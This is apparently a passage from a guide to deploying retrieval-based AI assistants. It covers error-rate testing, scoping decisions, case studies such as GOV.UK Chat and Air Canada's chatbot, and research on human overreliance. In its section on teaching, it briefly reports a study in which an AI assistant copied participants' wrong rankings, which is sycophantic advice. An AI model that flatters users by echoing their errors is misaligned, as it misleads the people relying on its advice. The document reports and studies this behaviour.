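Checking less is reasonable as evidence of reliability builds up, but people can easily stop too soon. Suppose 5% of the policy assistant's answers on a topic are wrong, which is above the break-even rate, and a check catches 80% of errors. An employee who checks 20 answers has a 44% chance of finding no errors, and may conclude that checking is a waste of time. The employee would need about 120 checks in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%, and would need to do this separately for lookups and for questions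 that combine documents.

Once staff stop checking, they stop finding errors that could correct their belief. A company that drops routine checks on lookups should therefore keep checking a random sample. Checking 35 of every 700 lookups would cost €175. If the error rate rose from 2% to 20% after an update, staff would find about six errors in the sample instead of one or none.

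## Deciding what the system may be used for

Random checks show how the assistant performs on questions it already answers. Before that, someone has to decide which questions it may answer, for whom, and whether its answers go straight to employees. A vendor's demonstration is weak evidence for this decision, even if every answer in it is correct.

An assistant that gets 10% of questions wrong has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting through a demonstration of 20 randomly chosen questions without an error. A vendor can also choose the questions. The policy assistant gets only 2% of single-document lookups wrong, so it has a 67% chance of answering 20 of them without an error, and viewers would not see how much worse it does when it has to combine documents.

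### From a demonstration to a limit for each type of question

To get better evidence, the company could do the following:

1. Collect questions that employees have actually sent to the help desk, in their own words.
2. Sort them by topic, by whether one document or several are needed to answer them, and by how much a wrong answer would cost.
3. Add questions the assistant shouldn't answer, or should answer only in part, such as one about a benefit that the files don't mention.
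4. Write down the highest acceptable error rate for each type before anyone sees a result.
5. Have someone who knows the policies write the correct answers, then run each question several times and in several wordings.
6. Set the scope separately for each type.

The questions in the third step need their own limit, because a model can do well on everything else and still fail them. The best language model in Demir's test made errors about three times as often when the right answer was missing.

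For answers that nobody will check, the break-even rates for checking can serve as limits. With the costs assumed earlier, these were 31% for train fares, 3% for ordinary questions about leave and 0.3% for parental leave. The lower the limit, the more test questions the company needs. If an assistant answers n random questions without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

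If an assistant answers 300 questions without an error, the 95% upper bound on its true error rate is about 1%, because an assistant with an error rate of 1% or more would do this at most 5% of the time.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Questions needed if the assistant makes no errors | Questions needed if it makes one error |
|---|---|---|
| 31% (train fares) | 9 | 14 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 3% (ordinary leave questions) | 99 | 157 |
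| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.3% (parental leave) | 998 | 1,580 |

The company could test the system's answers about train fares in a morning, but it probably hasn't received a thousand different questions about parental leave. It can't show by testing that the system's answers about leave are safe to use unchecked, so a person should check them even if the system does well on the test.

A strict test also rejects good systems. An assistant that gets 2% of leave questions wrong is within the 3% limit, but it has only a 14% chance of answering 99 questions without an error. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that the assistant is too unreliable to use. The team can test more questions, or release the assistant with checks and add the checked answers to the sample.

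These figures assume that the questions are independent. Thirty questions asked ten times each aren't 300 independent tests, because a system that gets a question wrong once may get it wrong every time. Three hundred questions about the same page aren't independent either, since one outdated rule on the page could make many of the answers wrong.

### Repeated runs and reworded questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy drops when a model has to be right every time. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants, and ran each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of getting all four variants right in four runs each averaged 86%.

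The results for one of the five, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, suggest that asking variants of a question finds more errors than repeating the same wording. Carbon's single-try accuracy was 95.6%. If its runs had been independent, it would have answered about 84% of questions correctly in all four runs (0.956⁴), but it did so for 93.8%. Its answers to the same question thus tended to be all right or all wrong. It got all four variants right in all four runs in 80.5% of groups, close to the 77.4% expected if the variants were unrelated questions. For finding errors, then, a variant is almost as good as a new question.

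Repeated runs are still worthwhile, because about half of the shortfall across the 18 models came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

These percentages don't predict how often a policy assistant will fail. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, and the models they tested had no documents to search. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On groups of questions without images, the nine best models answered every question correctly 83% to 97% of the time.

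In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. The policy assistant could easily make the same error by giving the usual rule at other companies, so its test should include rules on which the company differs from most employers.

### How builders test

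Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people who were building language models into Microsoft products, then surveyed the company's developers. Of the 332 responses, 182 covered language models. Of those 182 respondents, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, while only 29.6% had tried running automated tests on a schedule. Fewer than 3% of the people emailed responded, and the figures are two years old, so they are only a rough guide to current practice.

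One interviewee said that engineers often expect a model to pass every test, as ordinary software should. The interviewee saw nothing wrong with 63 failures on a benchmark, because they showed the system's limits. Failures are the most useful part of a benchmark result when deciding what the system may be used for, because they indicate which types of question to exclude.

Another interviewee listed three safeguards: the model's training, the instructions in its prompt, and a filter on inputs and outputs. Nahar and colleagues accept only the filter as a real safeguard and say the other two give a false sense of security. A deployer who relies only on a prompt instruction to keep a topic out of scope may have the same false sense of security, and should test whether the model follows the instruction.

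All the teams interviewed released new features in stages, first to a small group and then to more people if nothing went wrong. This limits the harm from errors that the tests missed and provides real questions for the next test.

Smaller teams may have less to work with. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners building products such as banking chatbots and call summaries. The practitioners' test sets were often just a list of examples in a shared document. For everyday changes, they looked at a handful of outputs and judged them by feel. One said formal human review was practical only about once a month.

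In one team, three developers spent an hour or two trying about 100 queries and settled on the prompt if the results looked good. A hundred is a reasonable number, because if all 100 answers to random questions are right, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. But if the developers notice only half of the wrong answers, the bound doubles to about 6%. They also wrote the queries themselves, so they may have missed questions that confuse real users.

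The practitioners did test irrelevant and nonsensical questions, because they knew that users would try them. Many teams could copy this habit cheaply.

### GOV.UK Chat

The British government launched GOV.UK Chat to the public almost three years after its first prototype. The assistant uses RAG to answer questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services from the guidance on the GOV.UK website. The team's published accounts of its tests show how evidence can shape decisions about what a system may be used for.

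The 2023 pilot had five phases of about two weeks each, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Only government staff used the system in the first three, and some of them tried to make it misbehave. A dozen users took part in the fourth phase, and the team invited 1,000 to the fifth. Of 157 people who answered a survey, nearly 70% found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied.

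Experts who graded a sample of the answers found that accuracy fell short of what GOV.UK requires. The system also made up a few answers, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate. The team left the system in testing and kept improving it, though a deployer who looked only at the survey might have launched it.

The Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports three mistaken beliefs among users. Some thought an answer would be inaccurate only if they had asked the question badly. Others thought answers couldn't be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK, or that they would spot any inaccuracies. People with these beliefs see no reason to click links to the original guidance, so the links offer them little protection.

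The team first tried putting a warning on the start page, and then on a separate page before the chat, but neither worked well enough. It moved the warning into the chat, as a series of short messages that appear one at a time. The user responds by choosing "I understand" or "tell me more". The messages explain hallucination and warn that a wrong answer can sound confident.

After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be inaccurate. That share was much higher than before, but the team had worded the earlier question slightly differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. About one in five participants still didn't understand the risk, so the permitted uses have to be safe for people like them too.

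The team judged later versions on six criteria, which the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) sets out:

- whether answers stick to the retrieved guidance
- whether they address the question, and how often the system answers at all
- whether the facts are accurate
- whether anything necessary is missing
- whether performance is consistent
- whether an answer could embarrass the government

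Each new version had to improve at least one of these without making any other worse. This rule stops a team from raising accuracy just by making the system refuse more questions. Language models scored answers, experts read conversations, and live monitoring flagged possible problems for people to review.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, which it credits to both the team's work and better models. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the other 10% of answers addressed part of the question. In two further pilots, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version, and 641 people asked 2,670 in the GOV.UK app.

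The assistant now answers 88% of the questions within its scope, partly because it asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous. If the 90% figure is a share of the answers it gives, then out of 100 such questions, about 79 get a fully accurate answer, 9 get an answer that is not fully accurate, and 12 get none.

The 90% figure is an average across all topics. Someone deciding whether the assistant should answer visa questions would need the figure for visas, which could be much lower. The team also doesn't say whether it used the same questions to get the 76% and the 90%, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

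The launch was gradual as well. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the team made the assistant available to users of the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity. Over the next seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and the assistant performed as well as it had in the latest pilot. The team officially launched it on 14 May. The assistant doesn't give advice, tells users when to check the original guidance, and for now works only in the app.

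### Air Canada's chatbot and the Home Office's summaries

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns a chatbot that answered questions about refunds. Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for bereaved passengers after their grandmother died in November 2022. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted it. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund.

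The airline argued that Moffatt could have followed a link to the correct rule on its website. The tribunal rejected this argument because Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. It found that the company hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

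The ruling doesn't show that Air Canada held a false belief about language models. The company didn't say what kind of chatbot it was, and the ruling doesn't record whether anyone tested it or what managers expected of it. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. But any deployer can avoid this error by having the assistant link to the refund rules instead of restating them.

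*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, examines two AI tools that the Home Office uses in every asylum decision. One of them summarises the claimant's case. The group found that these summaries had higher error rates in spot checks than in the pilot, and that Home Office experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July.

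That percentage matters little for measuring the error rate, because precision depends mainly on the number of checks. Three hundred random checks give nearly the same precision whether there are 10,000 summaries or 100,000. The checks were apparently enough to show that the pilot's results had been too optimistic. But they can't protect the people whose summaries nobody checked, and an error could cause a claimant to lose their case.

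The group's findings show why a pilot can't permanently settle what a system may be used for, though they don't show what officials believed about the tools. A deployer should decide before launch what to do if the error rate in use is higher than in the pilot. For example, an expert could check every summary until the rate falls.

### Narrower topics, abstention, quotations and human release

The simplest way for a company to limit what the assistant answers is to exclude topics. This works well for parental leave, because software can usually recognise a question about it. Questions that require combining documents are harder to exclude, because they can look like simple lookups. The answer to "Will I get my bonus?", for example, may depend on both the bonus policy and the leave policy if the employee took unpaid leave.

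It helps to decide before launch which topics the system won't discuss, and to tell users what they are. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. At first it contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot soon stopped answering certain political questions, which led to speculation that the administration had interfered.

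The system can also abstain when it lacks support for an answer. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about policy and economic development from World Bank reports. One model drafts an answer and another compares it with the retrieved passages. If the passages support too few of the claims, or the sources disagree too much, the assistant declines to answer, gives a reason and suggests other ways to ask.

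When AVA had about 50 reports, it declined 40% to 70% of questions. After the library grew to more than 4,000 reports in July 2025, it declined fewer than 10%. A company whose assistant declines too often should therefore look for missing documents before it lowers the standard for answering. But the lower rate doesn't prove that the additional answers were right. The evidence on AVA's accuracy comes largely from its users. In a survey of 118 users, 82% agreed that its answers were accurate and trustworthy.

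When a system declines to answer some questions, people can also come to trust its other answers too much. One user concluded from AVA's refusals that "it does not fabricate". Refusals can be a good sign, but they don't guarantee that the answers a system does give are correct.

A more restrictive design allows only quotations. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a system that answers questions about research papers by copying passages from them. They call it "hallucination-free" in the title. The system can't invent a sentence, but it can choose an irrelevant one or leave out the one that matters.

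The researchers tested this step on 100 pairs of a question and a retrieved passage, after marking the words in each passage that they considered relevant. Their best model found only 45% of the relevant words, and 65% of the words it selected were relevant. The sample was small, and the researchers acknowledge that relevance was partly a matter of opinion, but the model clearly missed many relevant words.

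If the assistant quoted the old handbook, an employee would still read that parental leave is 12 weeks. If an employee asks about the bonus, the assistant could quote both rules, but the employee would have to combine them and might make a mistake. Quotation works best for questions that a single current passage answers in full.

Finally, the assistant can draft answers that a person reviews before sending. This allows a broad scope, but the reviewer needs the time and the sources to find errors.

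A deployer can compare the costs of most of these choices for the policy assistant. Suppose 700 questions come in, 500 of them lookups, and every wrong answer costs €200. The help desk handles whatever the assistant doesn't, at €10 per question, and gets 5% of answers wrong. A reviewer costs €5 per answer and corrects 80% of the errors. An assistant that can abstain declines 60% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also 10% of those it would have got right.

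| Scope | Wrong answers | Staff time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers everything | 70 | €0 | €14,000 |
| It answers only lookups | 20 | €2,000 | €6,000 |
| It abstains when unsure | about 33 | €1,050 | €7,700 |
| It answers everything, but a person releases answers that combine documents | 22 | €1,000 | €5,400 |
| No assistant | 35 | €7,000 | €14,000 |

In this example, an unrestricted assistant costs as much as having none, and each of the other choices saves €6,300 or more. The ranking changes if the reviewer catches only half of the errors, because human release then costs €9,000 and limiting the assistant to lookups becomes the cheapest choice. That option assumes that software can tell lookups from the other questions. Quotation isn't in the table because it is unclear how often employees would misread or wrongly combine the quoted rules.

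### When the scope is too narrow

A deployer who trusts the assistant too little may refuse to deploy it until it makes no errors. In a comment on the 2024 article about GOV.UK Chat's design, a local council employee asked whether it wouldn't be better to wait until there were no more hallucinations. Waiting would avoid the assistant's errors, but the help desk alone gives 35 wrong answers in the table, compared with 20 if the assistant handles the lookups. On these figures, a complete ban costs the company €8,000 more than a limited release.

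People may also use other AI systems. The Government Digital Service cites figures from the regulator Ofcom showing that three quarters of online adults in the UK read AI-generated search summaries at least sometimes. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) discusses an example from the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Someone who wants to set up a small charity searches Google for the cost, and an AI summary gives it as £40 by post or £13 online. The actual fees for registering a company, as listed on the government's website, are £124 by post and £100 online.

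The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. It is judging its own product and gives no figures for the others, but consumer assistants are the right comparison for a public body whose users will ask a chatbot whether or not it offers one.

Results from AVA suggest an approved assistant can replace other tools. Among people who used AVA, 24% reported using another AI service in the previous week, compared with 80% of those still waiting for access. People with access chose whether to use AVA, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If an approved assistant's scope is narrow, people can go back to other tools. One AVA user said "I'm just going to go and use Google" if it kept answering "I don't know".

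An employee who gives up on the policy assistant may likewise ask a public chatbot about parental leave. The chatbot may give a figure common at other companies, and the employer won't find out unless the employee acts on it. The company can reduce this risk by counting the questions its assistant declines on each topic. If many concern a topic the files cover, the team should include that topic in its next test and open it to employees if the assistant stays within the limit.

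## Correcting wrong beliefs

A manager may set an assistant's scope too wide, or an employee may give up on it too soon, because they are wrong about what it can do. Researchers have tried to correct such beliefs by adding explanations and sources to answers, by building systems whose answers include a level of certainty, and by teaching people how language models work.

A correction can make people reject too many right answers. Suppose 10% of the policy assistant's answers are wrong, and staff act on 60% of the wrong answers and 95% of the right ones. After a course on AI errors, they act on 30% of the wrong answers and 75% of the right ones. Each wrong answer that somebody acts on costs €200, and each rejected answer costs €10 of the help desk's time. The total cost per 100 answers falls from €1,285 to €895. But for questions about train fares, where an error costs €20, the total rises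 from €205 to €355. The best corrections make people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, so a study needs to measure both rejection rates.

### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses included an explanation, some had links to three sources, and some had both. Participants could open the links but not search the web.

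| What the response contained | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers right if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 63% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 72% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 69% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 74% |

When Theta gave only an answer, participants agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

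Theta's 50% accuracy favours any design that makes people suspicious. The last column is calculated from the measured rates and assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate model. In that calculation, explanations and sources together give the most right answers, and sources alone do better only when accuracy is below about 57%. A deployer might still prefer sources alone where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

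Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer only 37% of the time, even though the links were real and mostly accurate. People who had sources but didn't open them were right 24% of the time. Links can also change what people do without correcting their mental model of the assistant, since most of Degachi and colleagues' participants didn't conclude from links that it had searched the web.

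Contradictions helped people notice errors. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions.

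Sources can do harm when they seem to support a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then read the answer and sources from a RAG system called CORA and judge whether each source supported that answer. The physicians could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

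| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The physicians had good reason to take the sources seriously. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in a source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But they had little protection when CORA was wrong and a source still seemed to support it. The table includes few cases where CORA was wrong, and a physician who already found its answer convincing may have judged the sources more generously, so the table can't show how much the sources changed anyone's mind. An employee who opens the old handbook and reads "12 weeks" is in the same position,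 and will probably become more confident in the wrong figure.

Explanations can instead describe the quality of an answer. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 crowd workers pairs of RAG answers, one based on better passages. The workers said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with notes about each answer's sources, the support for each statement, or the topics it left out. They trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without notes and in 165 with them. Some had preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

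All the notes were true, and some stated that an answer had no traceable source. A real assistant can't detect its own faults that reliably. Six of the workers also supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Łajewska and Balog measured which of two answers people preferred, so their result doesn't show whether anyone would reject a bad answer shown alone.

The form of an explanation may also matter. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* (2026), Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists rely on a model more appropriately, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Perhaps a specialist can spot a faulty step more easily than a faulty item in a list. But reasoning can also cancel the advantage of expertise. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI gave a wrong suggestion without reasoning, tutors answered 66%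 of the questions incorrectly, compared with 75.5% for lay participants. When both groups saw only the AI's reasoning, their error rates no longer differed significantly.

### Systems that state their certainty

A system could warn readers when its answers are doubtful. *I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) presents CERTA, a RAG system built to do this. An embedding model measures how similar the question is to the retrieved text, and the software adds that score to the language model's input as the system's certainty, with an instruction to be honest about it. A longer version also compares a first draft of the answer with the question and with the text, then averages the three scores.

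The researchers tested two models on 30 questions, each with relevant, incomplete and irrelevant text. Ordinary RAG produced "I don't know" 106 times. A simple instruction to be honest about certainty raised this to 124, and adding the similarity score raised it to 149. The longer version did no better, at 142. CERTA never replaced one answer with another, so it can hold back a wrong answer but not correct it.

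Only six of the questions were about facts. The rest asked for preferences or moral judgments, or invited the model to agree with the user, so "I don't know" was often a reasonable reply even with relevant text. Di Scala and colleagues haven't tested CERTA with users, so nobody knows yet whether it changes what people trust.

Similarity is also a poor measure of certainty for the policy assistant. A page about parental leave in the old handbook closely resembles a question about parental leave, so CERTA could give the answer "12 weeks" a high score.

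There is some evidence that people respond to stated doubt. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's probabilities. A deployer should check a certainty score against test results before showing it to staff. If only 70 of 100 answers with a stated certainty of 90% are right, the score will make people trust the assistant too much.

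### Teaching people how models work

Explaining how language models work seems the most direct way to correct a folk theory. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools, and one presented them as companions. A control group watched no video.

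Among 470 participants in November 2024, those who saw the companion video credited models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions, than the others did (2.76 against 2.40 on a seven-point scale). The effect appeared again in August 2025, when 604 new participants also answered factual questions with responses from Theta. But the videos made little difference to how often people agreed with Theta overall. They agreed 76% of the time without a video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video.

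The machine video did make people more cautious about responses that contradicted themselves. Its viewers agreed with 57% of these responses, compared with 62% across all participants. But half of those responses were correct, so the extra caution may have led people to reject as many right answers as wrong ones. Chen and colleagues measured beliefs about mental capacities, and correcting the belief that a model looks up answers in a database might have had a different effect.

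Practice may work better than explanation alone. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a satisfactory response, then trying it and judging the result. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts or their own. Half of the suggested prompts left out important information.

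The 76 pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for 40 pupils who hadn't attended. They accepted 74.4% of the good prompts, compared with 79.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is close to the desired pattern, though it concerns prompts rather than answers. After accepting a poor prompt, the workshop group also asked follow-up questions about twice as often, and it scored modestly higher at the end.

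The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable instead of randomly and left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also found that pupils' own ratings of their knowledge and trust didn't reliably predict what they did. A company that judges a course by asking staff how much they learned could therefore get a misleading result.

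Training in prompting has had weaker effects. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did this before and after a lesson on prompting. After the lesson, the AI copied the participants' wrong rankings less often, but their errors still affected its advice. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people repeated their tasks using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8.

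Longer training doesn't fully protect professionals from AI errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group offered unaltered suggestions scored 84.9%, while the group offered suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points on the cases that contained them.

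All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial does show that deployers shouldn't remove other checks just because their staff have had training.

Publishing error rates is another option. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes simple summaries of a system's expected performance, since a benchmark score of 85% means little to most users. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which information about a system's accuracy could increase people's reliance on it, which helps those who trust the system too little. But if staff who use the policy assistant hear only that it is 90% accurate, they may trust it even more on questions that combine documents, where it is right 70% of the time.

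### Changing the workflow instead

These experiments measured what people did with individual answers, prompts and diagnoses, not deployment decisions such as choosing a different system, narrowing the current system's scope or adding a check. This gap matters because researchers disagree about whether to correct people's beliefs or change the workflow so that wrong beliefs do less harm.

The case for teaching is that people can use what they learn with any system. An employee who understands why models invent answers may be more careful with a public chatbot, which the company doesn't control. The best evidence for this view is the French workshop, where pupils applied general habits to tasks they hadn't practised.

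The reason to change the workflow is that some people will always miss the lesson. After GOV.UK Chat's onboarding, about one in five research participants still didn't know that its answers could be inaccurate. The trained physicians presumably knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but its mistakes still lowered their scores. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that AI literacy may not be enough without changes to the systems. But the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people don't always review AI output effectively, so human review isn't a complete solution.

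*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about research at the university, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion is a simple change that should therefore preserve more independent judgments, including those of people who think the AI is always right.

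Working more independently of an AI doesn't necessarily produce more right answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows*, randomly assigned 70 clinicians to different ways of working with an AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians made better diagnoses than with conventional resources whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Neither order automatically beat the AI alone. If an AI is right more often than the person using it, some deference to it is useful, so a company should test a new order before adopting it.

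The choice also depends on whose belief is wrong. If an employee thinks the policy assistant looks up answers in a database, software that sends every question about parental leave to the help desk will protect them anyway. But a deployer who believes this may see no need for such software. It therefore makes sense to mainly teach the few people who set the scope and the checks, and to rely on the workflow to protect everyone else. This advice is based on who makes which decisions, and the experiments didn't test it.

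### A procedure for closing the gap

The aim for these few people is to bring the calibration gap close to zero for each type of question. The French workshop gives some support for having people make predictions and then see the results, although it combined this with other teaching. A team could do it as follows:

1. Everyone who helps set the scope or the checks writes down the accuracy they expect for each type of question, and which answers they would have someone check.
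2. The team tests the assistant on about 100 questions of each type. It shows each person their prediction next to the result, along with some of the wrong answers.
3. Each person revises their choice of checks and scope, and the team records what changed.
4. The team repeats the exercise with new questions while the system is still the same.
5. After any change to the model, the search settings or the documents, everyone predicts again before seeing new results.

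Suppose the personnel manager predicts 90% accuracy on questions that combine documents, and the assistant gets 70%, a gap of +20 points. In the next round, the manager predicts 75% and the assistant gets 71%, which reduces the gap to +4. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the measured accuracy is about 9 points either way, so the remaining gap is too small for the test to show that the manager's belief is still wrong.

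The fourth step is easy to skip, but without it the company can't tell whether the manager's predictions improved or the gap shrank by luck. If the company had updated the model straight after the first round and accuracy had risen to 85%, the gap would have shrunk to +5 even if the manager still predicted 90%.

The team should also measure whether staff use the assistant's answers better. Staff can answer some test questions themselves, then see the assistant's answers, a few of them wrong, and reconsider their own. In a test of this kind by Chanda and colleagues, physicians adopted CORA's right answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own right answer in 64.6% of the cases where CORA was wrong. If training raises the first rate but lowers the second, staff have just become more trusting. If the gap closes but staff still pass on wrong answers, the cause is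 probably something other than their beliefs, such as too little time to check.
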